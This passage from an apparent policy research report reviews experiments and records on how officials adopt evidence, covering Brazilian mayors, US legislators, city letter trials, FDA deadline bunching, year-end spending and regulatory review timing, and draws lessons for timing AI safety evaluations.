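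For the experiment on adoption, the researchers chose letters reminding taxpayers to pay, a cheap policy with good evidence behind it. The sample was 1,818 mayors at a convention in October and November 2016. The researchers invited a random 881 of them, by email and text message, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A local instructor explained the letters, showed a template, summarised the results of several trials and took questions. Mayors who came also received a printed brief. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they used such letters.

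About 31.7% of the municipalities in the control group used the letters. Attending the session raised that rate by 10.3 percentage points, but only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. To estimate the effect of attending, Hjort and colleagues compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and in effect divided the difference by the share who attended. Comparing mayors who came with mayors who stayed away would have been misleading, because those who came were younger, more likely to have a degree, and perhaps already keener on tax reform. An invitation alone therefore raised the use of letters by about 0.379 × 10.3 = 3.9 points, so someone who invites 100 similar governments to a similar briefing should expect about four extra adoptions.

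Neither figure is precise. The estimate of 10.3 points has a standard error of 5.3, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points. The estimates were similar whether mayors or finance staff answered, so mayors are unlikely to have simply told the interviewers what they wanted to hear.

The briefing also changed beliefs. The instructor had told mayors that letters raise tax compliance by about 12%, and more than a year later, attendance had moved beliefs roughly 20% closer to that figure. Both mayors' and finance officials' beliefs became more accurate, so the information must have spread within town halls.

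It is less clear which part of the session mattered. Mayors learned what the trials had found, but the session also reminded them that the policy existed and gave them a template to copy. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation alone might have worked equally well. They found no increase in the use of financial incentives for taxpayers, which makes it less likely that the session worked merely by getting mayors to think about tax collection.

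The timing was favourable because the mayors were about to start four-year terms in January, a predictable policy window in Kingdon's theory. But all the invited mayors heard the evidence at the same stage, so the experiment could not measure how much the timing helped. Timing also matters unusually little for reminder letters, because a mayor can start sending them in almost any month. An evaluator who wants to influence a budget or a bill has only a few dates to aim for, and a briefing that came a month late might have no effect.

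### How officials weigh a finding

The other Brazilian experiment took place at 14 meetings in 2017 and 2018, with 764 officials from 579 municipalities. Almost half were mayors. Each official predicted how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then bid for the result of a real study, knowing only its location and sample size, and afterwards revise their prediction.

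The officials bid for the information with tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. They bid an average of 45 of their 100 tickets, worth very roughly $36, and 99% bid something. This suggests that they wanted the information, although they were bidding experimental tickets and not money from a municipal budget.

Their revisions roughly follow a simple formula:

new belief = (1 − π) × old belief + π × finding

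Here π, the weight officials gave the new study, averaged about one-third. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then read a study reporting 0.1 would then predict about 0.3. Officials varied a lot. About 28% did not change their prediction at all, and 15% moved it in the wrong direction. Some of that variation arose because the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1.

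Officials also gave more weight to the first study they saw (about 0.37) than to the second (0.26). This is reasonable, since people who already have some evidence should respond less to more of it. But it means that a quick, rough AI evaluation that arrives first could reduce the influence of a slower, better one if officials don't notice the difference in quality.

Officials do often seem to miss this. The Colombian study in the experiment had 10.9 times as many participants as the Jamaican one. Under simple statistical assumptions, officials should have given it 10.9 times as much weight relative to their earlier beliefs. They gave it only 1.8 times as much. They did prefer bigger studies, but bid just 9% more for them.

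*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 162 of 526 eligible attendees at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, a mixture of government officials, development bank staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, then revised them after seeing new results. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied the estimated effect and its confidence interval in those results.

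The participants paid too little attention to the confidence intervals. They also responded more to results that were better than they expected than to results that were worse. Together, these biases could make them expect an effect almost 10% larger than if they had updated correctly. They would also be too sure of it, with a range of plausible effects 31% narrower than it should be. Government officials began with higher and firmer expectations than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

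Hjort and colleagues found no such preference for good news, but their test was weaker. They used four real studies, and the larger ones happened to report smaller effects, whereas Vivalt and Coville could vary the results. If the preference is real and extends to AI, officials would respond more to a reassuring safety evaluation than to an alarming one. That is a big assumption, because participants in both experiments judged programmes meant to help people, not products that might hurt them, and a minister who has just proposed an AI safety law may regard an alarming result as good news.

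Participants in Vivalt and Coville's study took precision into account more sensibly when they saw the sample size than when they saw an equivalent confidence interval. An evaluator could therefore report that a model succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts, instead of giving only a success rate and a confidence interval.

Toma and Bell studied how officials judge a programme's value from the size of its effect. In 2021 they ran an experiment with 192 federal employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. Each employee read about six hypothetical programmes and stated the highest cost at which they would support funding each one. The descriptions varied in how many people the programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it improved a final outcome or only an intermediate step.

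The main measure was an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an employee's valuation of a programme for each 1% change in its impact. An elasticity of 1 would mean that employees valued a programme with twice the impact twice as much. The elasticity was 0.33, so doubling the impact raised the valuation by only about 26%. Part of this weak response may reflect genuine preferences, since officials can have good reasons to value a programme beyond its measured impact. But two simple aids changed the answers, which suggests that the arithmetic was also difficult. Showing employees two similar programmes side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26, so that doubling the impact raised valuations by about 51%. Showing them the annual cost per person, which they could have calculated from numbers already on the page, raised the elasticity by 0.20, so that doubling the impact raised valuations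 by about 44%.

Expertise made people only somewhat more sensitive to impact. A sample of 500 members of the US public had an elasticity of 0.21. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that, among the federal employees, experience of similar funding decisions went with greater sensitivity, but familiarity with evaluation did not. An AI evaluator could test whether it helps officials to see a new model's results next to its predecessor's, so that they don't have to guess whether a score is high.

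### Briefing legislators

Unlike mayors, who can often act alone, legislators need their colleagues' votes, and they face more bills than they can study. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with the 116th US Congress, which sat in 2019 and 2020. The trial tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, an outreach programme on child and family policy that did no lobbying. Its staff found out what evidence congressional offices needed and helped researchers respond quickly to their questions.

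An earlier pilot led to new contacts and requests for evidence. It could not establish whether legislators then made more use of research, so Crowley and Scott ran the trial to find out, as they explain in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology). Toma and Bell describe the outreach as effective. Greater use of research does not necessarily change the law, because an office can use research to rewrite a bill or to defend one it has already written, which is symbolic use in Weiss's sense.

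Unusually, the congressional offices in the programme asked researchers for evidence, so the researchers did not have to guess when Congress would be ready for it. For AI evaluators, the same approach would mean keeping results and staff available to answer questions within days, as well as publishing scheduled reports. However, the trial cannot show how much the speed of the replies mattered, because the offices also got more relevant answers and personal contact with the researchers.

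Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, used a simpler treatment. He worked in a southern US state legislature for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest. He met about 75 legislators, randomly assigned which of them received research on pending bills, and measured whether the research changed their positions.

Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, argued from two field experiments that a briefing can also influence legislators who never receive it. Legislators who haven't studied a bill take cues from colleagues who have, so changing one person's position can change others'. An evaluator with time for only a few meetings might therefore start with the members whom others consult about technology. But those members also decide what their colleagues hear, and if only they are cleared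 to see a classified evaluation, the rest may follow a judgement they cannot check.

Cue-taking also makes such experiments harder to interpret. If briefed legislators persuade colleagues in the comparison group, the difference between the two groups shrinks and the briefing looks less effective than it was.

### Packaging

Spohn and colleagues surveyed 1,713 US local government employees in November 2025 to measure the effects of many features of a research summary at once. Each employee imagined working for a fictional city and compared pairs of programmes to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. Tables described each programme in 15 respects, such as its results, cost and how researchers had evaluated it, with details chosen at random. The employees said which programmes, if any, they would recommend. This method, a conjoint experiment, estimates how much each detail changes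 the chance of a recommendation.

| Difference between summaries | Change in chance of a recommendation, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable political conditions | +8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 |
| Fits existing staff, budget or programmes, instead of needing new ones | +5.4 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 |
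| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 (could be chance) |

Employees gave the most weight to the size of the effect, and about the same weight whether the estimate came from an experiment or a group discussion. They even rated programmes with large effects as better evaluated, which Spohn and colleagues call a halo effect. A striking score from an automated set of questions for an AI system might therefore influence officials as much as the same score from a careful study. The worked example in the previous section assumed that the government knew how accurate its test was, which this experiment suggests is optimistic.

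The unit used to report an effect also mattered. In the eviction scenario, the fictional city evicted 6% of low-income families, and the standard deviation among cities of its size was 3 percentage points. Cutting the rate to 4.5% could be described as a reduction of 1.5 percentage points, half a standard deviation, or 25%. Employees were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when the summary gave a percentage change than when it used either of the other units. AI evaluators face the same choice. If a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task from 2% to 4%, the increase can be reported as a doubling or as two percentage points. Reporting both figures is fairer, since either can mislead alone.

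The experiment's nearest measure of timing was the year of the evaluation, which ranged from 1981 to 2022 and had only a small effect on recommendations. Giving little weight to an evaluation's age may be harmless for an eviction programme, but AI results go out of date much faster. Officials who treat the two alike will rely on old safety results for too long unless the evaluator states when a result should expire.

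The sample limits how far these findings apply. Fewer than 1% of invited employees responded. Of those who did, 71.5% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and only 2.5% held elected office. Respondents also had nothing at stake, whereas a minister responsible for a decision may have more reason to ask how good the study was.

There is less evidence on length. In pilot surveys, Spohn and colleagues compared tables with fewer than 10 details against tables with more than 20 and found no systematic difference in respondents' choices. But both tables fit on a screen, and a two-page brief and a 60-page technical report differ far more in length. In Brazil, the researchers emailed a link to the policy brief to invited mayors who had missed the session, and relatively few clicked it. Those mayors had already passed up the session, though, so this does not prove that a meeting works better than a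 document.

There is clearer evidence that the messenger matters. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two US states between 2016 and 2018, in which a non-partisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, by Vivalt, Coville and Kc, reports another choice experiment, in which development officials chose between education programmes. The sample was 156 policy professionals at five workshops, according to World Bank slides. The policymakers would accept an effect on school enrolment 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. These results suggest that an AI finding would have more influence if it came from someone the official already trusts, perhaps a scientific adviser in the same department, than if it came from the developer.

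Studies conflict somewhat on whether officials prefer local evidence. Vivalt and colleagues found that policymakers preferred evidence from another region over a local evaluation only if the estimated effect was 5.8 points larger. Nakajima (2021) found that US education officials preferred studies from places like their own but did not care whether a study was experimental or observational. In Spohn's experiment, the Brazilian officials valued studies from Colombia and Jamaica no more than studies from the US, but they had no Brazilian studies to choose from. Officials may care whether a study is local without distinguishing much among foreign ones. A widely used AI model is largely the same product in London and São Paulo, so a local evaluation would have to add something specific to the country, such as a test against the software its hospitals run.

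Several results support giving officials something they can act on. The Brazilian mayors received a template, the US federal employees said that turning evidence into action was their main difficulty, and the local employees preferred programmes that fitted what they already had. Research documents seldom provide such practical help. Spohn and colleagues used a language model to classify 15,995 policy research documents and found that about 88% reported the evaluation method, about 30% gave costs, and fewer than 12% discussed the political context. The model may have misclassified some documents, but the gaps are large.

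An AI evaluator could add a page explaining which agency could respond to a finding, under what powers and at what cost. But recommending a response could make a neutral tester look like an advocate, and the US state legislators gave advocates less credence. The evaluator could avoid this by describing several possible responses and leaving someone else to argue for one of them.

### How to test timing

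None of these researchers randomised when officials received evidence relative to a vote or a budget. Zelizer's briefings covered bills already pending, and the Brazilian sessions took place just before new terms. The experiments therefore support claims about the effect of receiving evidence, and sometimes about the effect of how it is presented, but not about the effect of when it arrives.

Comparing well-timed and badly timed reports after the fact is a poor substitute for an experiment. People who know when a ministry will decide often also know its staff, and may write in a form the staff can use. If their reports have more influence, the cause could be the timing, the form or the relationship with staff. The studies in Oliver's review mention relationships at least as often as timing.

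Researchers could test the effect of timing directly by giving everyone the same briefing on randomly assigned dates. Half of a group of city governments might receive it six weeks before they draft their budgets, and the other half just after those budgets pass. The researchers would have to follow both halves through the next budget, because late evidence may delay a decision without preventing it. They would also need a finding that is safe to withhold for a few months, so they could not use an urgent warning about a dangerous model.

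The small number of national governments is a bigger obstacle. Suppose good timing raises adoption from 32% to 36%, about the same gain as an invitation produced in Brazil. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,200 governments in each group. A trial of that size is possible for a municipal policy in Brazil, which has 5,570 municipalities, but not for national AI policy, because the world has only about 200 national governments.

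A state legislature may be a better place to start, since it handles many bills in a session. Researchers could randomly assign each bill to an early briefing, before the committee settles the text, or a late one, just before the final vote, and then compare the amendments and votes. They should randomise bills rather than legislators, because members briefed early would otherwise pass the finding to colleagues who were supposed to hear it late.

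## Records of adoption, deadlines and budgets

Records of past decisions offer some clues about timing that experiments have not yet provided. They cover what governments did rather than what officials said they would do, and some go back decades. Researchers working from records don't control who received which evidence or when, so disputes about these studies are mostly over whether something other than the evidence explains what governments did.

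### What cities did after a trial

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities to see whether the cities kept using what they had tested. The cities ran the trials between 2015 and 2019 with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies findings from psychology to public services. Most trials tested a reworded letter, postcard or email, such as a simpler letter to people with unpaid traffic fines. The new versions raised the share of people who did what the city wanted, such as paying or registering, by an average of 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

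Adoption should have been easy, because each city's evidence came from its own residents, a new wording costs little, and the city's legal and communications staff had approved it before the trial. Each city also received a short non-technical report and a presentation. Staff mentioned the result years later in 15 cases, and remembered it correctly in 14 of them.

Starting in March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year contacting the departments involved and comparing their current letters with the trial versions. They counted a trial as adopted if the city had used any of the new versions afterwards, even if it had since stopped. By that measure, cities adopted 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The researchers also asked 118 people, mostly academics and staff of similar units, to predict the results.

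| Trials | Adopted | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 25% (4 of 16) | 11% |
| Positive but statistically insignificant effect | 25% (6 of 24) | 23% |
| Positive and significant effect | 30% (10 of 33) | 47% |
| Original city staff had left the department | 19% (5 of 27) | 18% |
| At least one of them was still there | 33% (15 of 46) | 44% |
| City had not sent the communication before | 12% (6 of 52) | 30% |
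| City already sent it | 67% (14 of 21) | 41% |

The forecasters' estimate of the overall adoption rate, 32%, was nearly right, but they wrongly expected cities to respond strongly to the evidence. Cities were almost as likely to adopt a version that had failed as one that had clearly worked. Adoption did rise with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third of trials to 38% in the top third, but that difference could be due to chance. City size made little difference. The best predictor by far was whether the city had been sending the letter before anyone tried to improve it.

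### Why the existing letters changed

DellaVigna and colleagues consider four explanations for that 55-point gap. One is the cost of materials, because a city has already budgeted for printing a letter it sends every year. But the gap was just as wide for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing. Cities adopted 5 of 6 trials of existing online messages and 4 of 24 trials of new ones. For paper messages, the figures were 9 of 14 and 2 of 28.

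Another possible explanation is that departments that already send letters are better run. The gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, although only ten cities had trials of both kinds. Departments within a city can also differ, so the researchers counted the forms each department had put online as a rough measure of its capacity. The departments in the trials looked much like their counterparts in similar cities, but those with an existing letter had posted more forms than those without one, so capacity may still explain part of the gap.

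Officials might also have had more faith in the letters they already sent than in new ones. The researchers think the opposite is more likely, because setting up a new letter takes extra work and staff were unlikely to agree to that work unless they had high hopes for the letter. When the researchers also controlled for many other differences between the trials, including policy area and staff seniority, the estimated gap rose slightly, to 60 points. It would probably have shrunk if similar, unmeasured differences were causing it.

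That leaves organisational inertia, the explanation they favour. A city that already sends a letter only has to change the wording, which is a small job, but nobody is responsible for sending a new letter again once the trial is over. In all 46 trials where a city didn't adopt a new communication, it sent nothing afterwards, even in two cases where the communication had an effect of more than 20 points.

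Evidence seems to affect adoption more when a routine already exists. Among the trials of existing letters, cities adopted the tested wording after 9 of the 10 trials with a significant result and 5 of the 11 without one. There were too few trials to rule out chance, but the difference suggests that officials respond to results when they have to choose a wording anyway.

Inertia could mean that a city lacked staff, money or interest, so the researchers surveyed officials responsible for 25 trials in which a successful version had gone unused, along with 45 officials from other cities. Both groups said it would help most if senior decision-makers made adoption a priority, and rated stronger evidence and reminders as least helpful. Officials may be inclined to blame their bosses, but the low rating for evidence fits what the cities did.

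The study has no data on when each report arrived relative to the next mailing or budget, so it can't compare well-timed reports with badly timed ones. Adoption was about as common for older trials as for recent ones. Still, the results suggest that an existing routine may matter more than a well-chosen date. If a city sends a tax letter every spring, a finding that misses one letter can go into the next, but a finding that requires a new letter has no regular mailing to join, even if the report was well timed.

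This is a reason for AI evaluators to get their results into documents that officials already produce, such as an annual threat assessment or a checklist for buying software. But AI results go out of date quickly, so these documents need frequent updates, and once a year may not be enough.

Two other datasets weakly support the same conclusion. Of 41 innovations funded by the US Agency for International Development, those that used an existing distribution network were about three times as likely to reach wide use, but existing networks are also cheaper, which may explain the difference. DellaVigna and colleagues also reanalysed the Brazilian experiment with mayors and estimated that the briefing had more influence where municipalities already sent reminder letters, but a different model fits the data about as well.

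The 27% figure also leaves out some influence. In 22% of trials, city staff said the work had led them to use similar wording elsewhere or to run more trials of their own. They reported this more often after significant results, and whether a letter already existed made no clear difference. Evidence may therefore have influence without an existing routine when it changes how officials think, which Weiss calls conceptual use. This part of the study is exploratory because it relies on what staff chose to mention.

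### Drug approvals before a deadline

A routine often comes with a deadline, which can affect how carefully officials read the evidence. The best-known studies concern the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees towards the cost of review, and in return the FDA promises to act on 90% of applications within a set time. The limit is six months for priority drugs. For most others it was twelve months at first and ten from 1997.

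*Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In the paper's original figures, 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others later left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the agency had itself missed many, and he put his raw data online. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. The gap shrank slightly but remained large. The percentages represent only about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others, so a handful of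 missing warnings mattered. A simple 95% confidence interval for the ten-point difference runs from about 2 to 18 points.

The claim is that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs and that this made its decisions worse. The first part is much easier to establish. If a deadline had no influence, the chance of approval would change gradually during a review. A pile-up of approvals just before the deadline followed by a sharp drop, which economists call bunching, would be hard to explain unless the deadline affected timing, especially if the pile-up moved whenever the deadline did.

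Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined the records of 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance of approval among drugs still waiting. Once the six-month limit applied to priority drugs, that chance was about eight times as high in month 6 as in month 4, and about twelve times as high as in month 8. Before the law set that limit, approval was less likely in month 6 than in month 4 or month 8. The drop after month 6 was uneven, because approvals stayed common in months 7 and 9.

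The standard drugs provide the better test because their deadline changed. Under the twelve-month limit, approvals peaked in month 12 and were rare in month 10. After Congress shortened the limit to ten months, the peak moved to month 10. If a property of the drugs had caused the peak, such as how long a certain kind of trial takes to check, the peak would not have moved by two months in the same year as the law.

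It is harder to show that the decisions got worse. Among 337 drugs approved under the deadlines, Carpenter and colleagues found that the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved near their deadlines, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. They controlled for the disease, the drug's priority status, how many drugs already treated the same disease, and the company's experience. Based on records of expert advisory meetings, they suggested that the FDA had cut short its final discussions, when staff settle the label and plan how to explain the risks.

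Still, the timing of drug approvals isn't random. Reviewers might approve the obviously safe drugs early and spend all the available time on the doubtful ones, so drugs approved near the deadline would cause more problems even if nobody had rushed. If so, drugs approved after the deadline should cause at least as many problems, because they took even longer. But the main comparison groups early approvals with those made after the deadline, so it can't test this directly.

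Two other studies cast some doubt on the safety finding. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) found that most easily quantified facts about an FDA review didn't predict later safety problems. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) found no significant difference in black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had challenged the original figures, co-wrote both. The second result is compatible with Carpenter's, since the same law also paid for more reviewers. The extra staff could have improved most reviews while the deadline made some worse.

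We can be fairly confident that the deadlines affected when the FDA acted. The safety problems are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from few drugs. Even if the problems are real, the deadlines may have done more good than harm, because faster reviews got useful drugs to patients sooner.

### The December surge

Regulators also bunch decisions before dates that are not legal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. December has about 8.5% of the days in a year, but it had 15% of approvals in the US and 21% in a combined sample from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea.

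Cohen and colleagues argue that officials want to finish pending work before a break. Formal review limits can't easily explain the surge, because they run from the date of each application and differ between countries. The FDA also reports its output by fiscal year, so officials who wanted a high annual total would hurry in September, when that year ends. The stronger evidence is that approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the US but not elsewhere, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the US or Europe.

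Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs approved in other months. In the US, this estimate is only weakly significant when drugs are compared with others for the same disease from the same year. The excess was larger in years when a bigger share of approvals fell in December, as one would expect if workload were the cause.

Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and the researchers saw no sign that they had spent longer under review, which suggests that regulators were not saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. The researchers also found no more reported harm from ordinary drugs submitted in February or priority drugs submitted in June, as companies would have to do if they were timing their riskiest applications to reach a tired regulator in December. The US result held after the researchers accounted for usage,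 which matters because drugs taken by more people collect more reports.

The data could show a false surge if some entries with unknown dates were assigned to the end of the month or year. This may affect the non-US approvals, which come from a commercial database. The US dates come from the FDA, and December is still the month with the most US approvals.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews in the US and EU cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure is based on 77 drugs approved each December and about 1,200 reported adverse effects for a typical drug. A 20% excess gives roughly 18,500 extra reports, of which about 1,400 would involve a death at the US rate of 7.6%. However, these reports record suspected adverse effects, which the drug may not have caused. The calculation also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug earlier. The estimate therefore suggests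 that the problem could be serious, but it shouldn't be treated as a count of deaths.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that rushed officials approve drugs instead of rejecting them because approvals are visible at once and people judge regulators by how many they make, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. Rejections may also rise in December, but their dates aren't public. AI testing has a similar asymmetry, since a company notices a delayed launch immediately but a missed flaw may go unnoticed for months. If a result reaches an official in the last days of a testing period, the evaluator should perhaps worry less about whether the official will decide than about whether anyone will read past the first page.

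### Money left at the end of the year

The same hurry affects spending. Most US agencies can no longer commit their annual funding after the fiscal year ends on 30 September. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) found that federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the year as in an average week before it, so that week accounted for nearly 9% of the year's contract spending.

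A late surge isn't necessarily wasteful, since a careful manager might keep a reserve for emergencies and spend it in September if none has occurred. Liebman and Mahoney therefore compared the quality of large information-technology projects, using the government's own ratings, and found that projects from the last week scored substantially lower. The Justice Department, which may carry over some unspent money for such projects, showed no similar decline. This supports the view that expiring money causes the waste, although Justice is only one department and may differ from the others in other ways.

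September is an unusual opportunity for an evaluator seeking money, because an official with funds about to expire may be glad to pay for a testing contract that would have had to compete with everything else in March. But the contract must be ready to sign and fit a purpose that Congress has already funded. The lower ratings are also a warning that testing equipment an agency buys in a week may not be what its staff need, and one-off money doesn't pay their salaries the following year.

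### Programme ratings and the president's budget

The record of the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which George W. Bush's administration introduced in 2002, suggests that good timing and a standard format are not enough to make officials use an evaluation. Budget officials answered a fixed list of questions about each programme's purpose, planning, management and results, and turned the answers into a score out of 100 and a short verdict such as "effective" or "ineffective". They rated about a fifth of federal programmes each year, in time for the president's next budget proposal. The people who needed the ratings also produced them, so no information could be lost in passing them on.

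In *Does Performance Budgeting Work?* (2006), the political scientists John Gilmour and David Lewis examined 234 programmes in the fiscal 2004 budget and found that those with higher scores tended to receive larger proposed increases. The relationship was modest and weakened once they took political support into account. It held only in departments traditionally associated with Democrats. One reading is that a Republican White House used the scores to choose among programmes it had no strong attachment to, and protected its favourites regardless of score. In another paper that year, Gilmour and Lewis found the link mainly among small and medium-sized programmes, which usually have fewer defenders than large ones.

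Even this modest relationship may overstate the influence of the ratings. The same office scored the programmes and drafted the budget, so an official who already planned to cut a programme could have given it a low score first, which would be symbolic use. Chile's budget office employs outside raters, which would reduce that risk.

The president's budget is also only a proposal, and the appropriations committees in Congress mostly ignored the ratings, partly because they had no say in the questions. The Obama administration then dropped the tool. A rating system can therefore fit one decision-maker's calendar and still have little effect on the final budget if somebody else decides it and doesn't trust the source. AI evaluators who work closely with the White House could have the same problem with Congress.

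### Rules issued late in a presidency

In the studies so far, being late mostly meant that officials were in a hurry, but the next Congress can cancel a US regulation that is issued late. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress overturn a new rule by a simple majority in both chambers, and senators can't filibuster the vote. The president must sign the resolution or Congress must override a veto, so the law is of little use against a rule the sitting president wants.

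The Congressional Review Act becomes powerful after an election. If an agency sends Congress a rule within roughly the last 60 working days of a session, the next Congress gets a fresh period in which to overturn it. Because Congress doesn't meet every day, those 60 days usually start between June and August. A new president whose party controls both chambers can then sign resolutions overturning rules that the previous administration finished in the autumn.

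The first rule overturned this way set standards for preventing injuries from repetitive work and heavy lifting. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration published it in November 2000 after working on it for about ten years. In January 2001, the National Academy of Sciences released a report that Congress had requested, which concluded that such work contributes to these injuries. In March, Congress passed a resolution overturning the rule, and George W. Bush signed it. The evidence was strong, but the legislators who opposed the rule objected mainly to its cost.

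Congress then used the law against 14 rules in 2017 from the end of Obama's presidency, three in 2021 from Trump's first term, and more than a dozen in 2025 from Biden's. Most late rules survive, since Congress has little time and picks targets that matter to its majority. This selection also makes it hard to measure the effect of lateness. Agencies may leave their most disputed rules until last, and these would attract opposition at any time. Comparing similar rules from just before and just after the cut-off would help, because agencies don't know the exact date until Congress adjourns.

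Once Congress has overturned a rule, the agency may not issue another in substantially the same form unless a new law allows it, so losing a rule can be worse than never having issued it. There is still no general federal standard of the kind Congress rejected in 2001.

To protect an AI testing rule from this risk, an agency would need to finish it by about June 2028, before the next presidential election. If the agency needed 18 months to turn a proposal into a final rule, it would have to publish the proposal by the end of 2026. Evaluation results would have to arrive before then to shape the choice of options. The current administration might still be able to use a result from the summer of 2028, but a rule based on it might not survive the next administration.

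### Looking for the same patterns in AI testing

Most of the decisions in these records recur often, so a government that decides badly soon gets another chance, and few voters hear about them. A city sends the same letter every year, and the FDA approves dozens of drugs. Governments decide only occasionally whether to license AI developers or restrict a model, and companies and security agencies try to influence those decisions. The 27% adoption rate therefore can't be used to predict how often governments will act on AI evaluations. In the cities, legal and political objections had been dealt with before the trial began, but in AI policy they may decide the outcome.

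The findings apply better to routine work inside AI testing, such as revising a set of test questions or checking a new version of a familiar model. An institute could track its own recommendations much as DellaVigna and colleagues tracked the letters. It would list every recommendation, note whether the recipient already had a procedure to change, and check the outcome two years later. The list would have to include results that nobody wanted, because a record of successes alone can't show why other findings went unused.

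The drug studies suggest checking whether safety reviews bunch up just before their deadline. If US officials finished 40 reviews under the June 2026 order, which has a 30-day limit, and each review was equally likely to finish on any day, about six or seven would finish in the last five days. The chance of 12 or more would be under 3%. Forty reviews would therefore be enough to reveal strong bunching, although it could simply mean that thorough tests take about a month.

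Learning whether the late reviews were worse would take far more reviews. Suppose serious flaws later turned up in 15% of models reviewed at the last minute and 5% of the rest, as in the corrected drug figures. With 20 models in each group, that would be about three flawed models in the first group and one in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Detecting a difference between those rates reliably would take about 140 models in each group, more than the government is likely to review for years. Testers could get an answer sooner by counting smaller and more common failures, such as safeguards that outsiders bypass within a month of release.

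Anyone checking whether reviews pile up before the deadline would also need access to their dates. Carpenter could study the FDA because its approvals and warnings were public, and the FDA could find his mistakes because he published his data. While the White House's testing framework stays secret and CAISI publishes little, only government officials will be able to look for this pattern, and outsiders won't be able to check their answer.

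## Assessments scheduled for a known decision in other fields

Some governments have tied scientific assessments to known decision dates for decades, and their records are more public than those of AI testing. The five cases here come from environmental regulation, technology policy and budgeting. In each, people have credited or blamed the assessment's timing for what a government did.

### US air quality standards

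The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit six common pollutants in outdoor air, including ozone, lead and fine particles. Amendments from 1977 require the agency to review the science and the limits every five years. The limits must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the EPA may not consider the cost of meeting them when it sets them. An administrator who wants a looser limit therefore has to justify it with the health evidence.

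A review begins with a long summary of the research, called an integrated science assessment. EPA staff then estimate the health risks at different limits and write a policy assessment, which sets out the limits the evidence could support. Seven outside scientists, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, comment on the drafts and usually recommend a range of limits. The administrator then follows the usual rulemaking process and must explain any departure from the committee's advice.

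The EPA completed 13 regular reviews of the health-based limits between 2006 and 2020, and none came within five years of the previous decision. The median gap was almost nine years.

| Pollutant | Years of final decisions | Gaps, in years (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 11, 8, 5 |
| Fine particles | 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020 | 9, 6, 8 |
| Lead | 1978, 2008, 2016 | 30, 8 |
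| Nitrogen dioxide | 1996, 2010, 2018 | 13, 8 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 1996, 2010, 2019 | 14, 9 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1994, 2011 | 17 |

Most of these reviews ended only after a lawsuit. The act lets anyone sue the EPA for missing a mandatory deadline. A judge can't choose the new limit but can order the agency to decide by a certain day. In 2004, a Missouri environmental group sued over the limit on lead, which hadn't changed since 1978. The court ordered a decision by autumn 2008, and the EPA cut the limit to a tenth of its old level.

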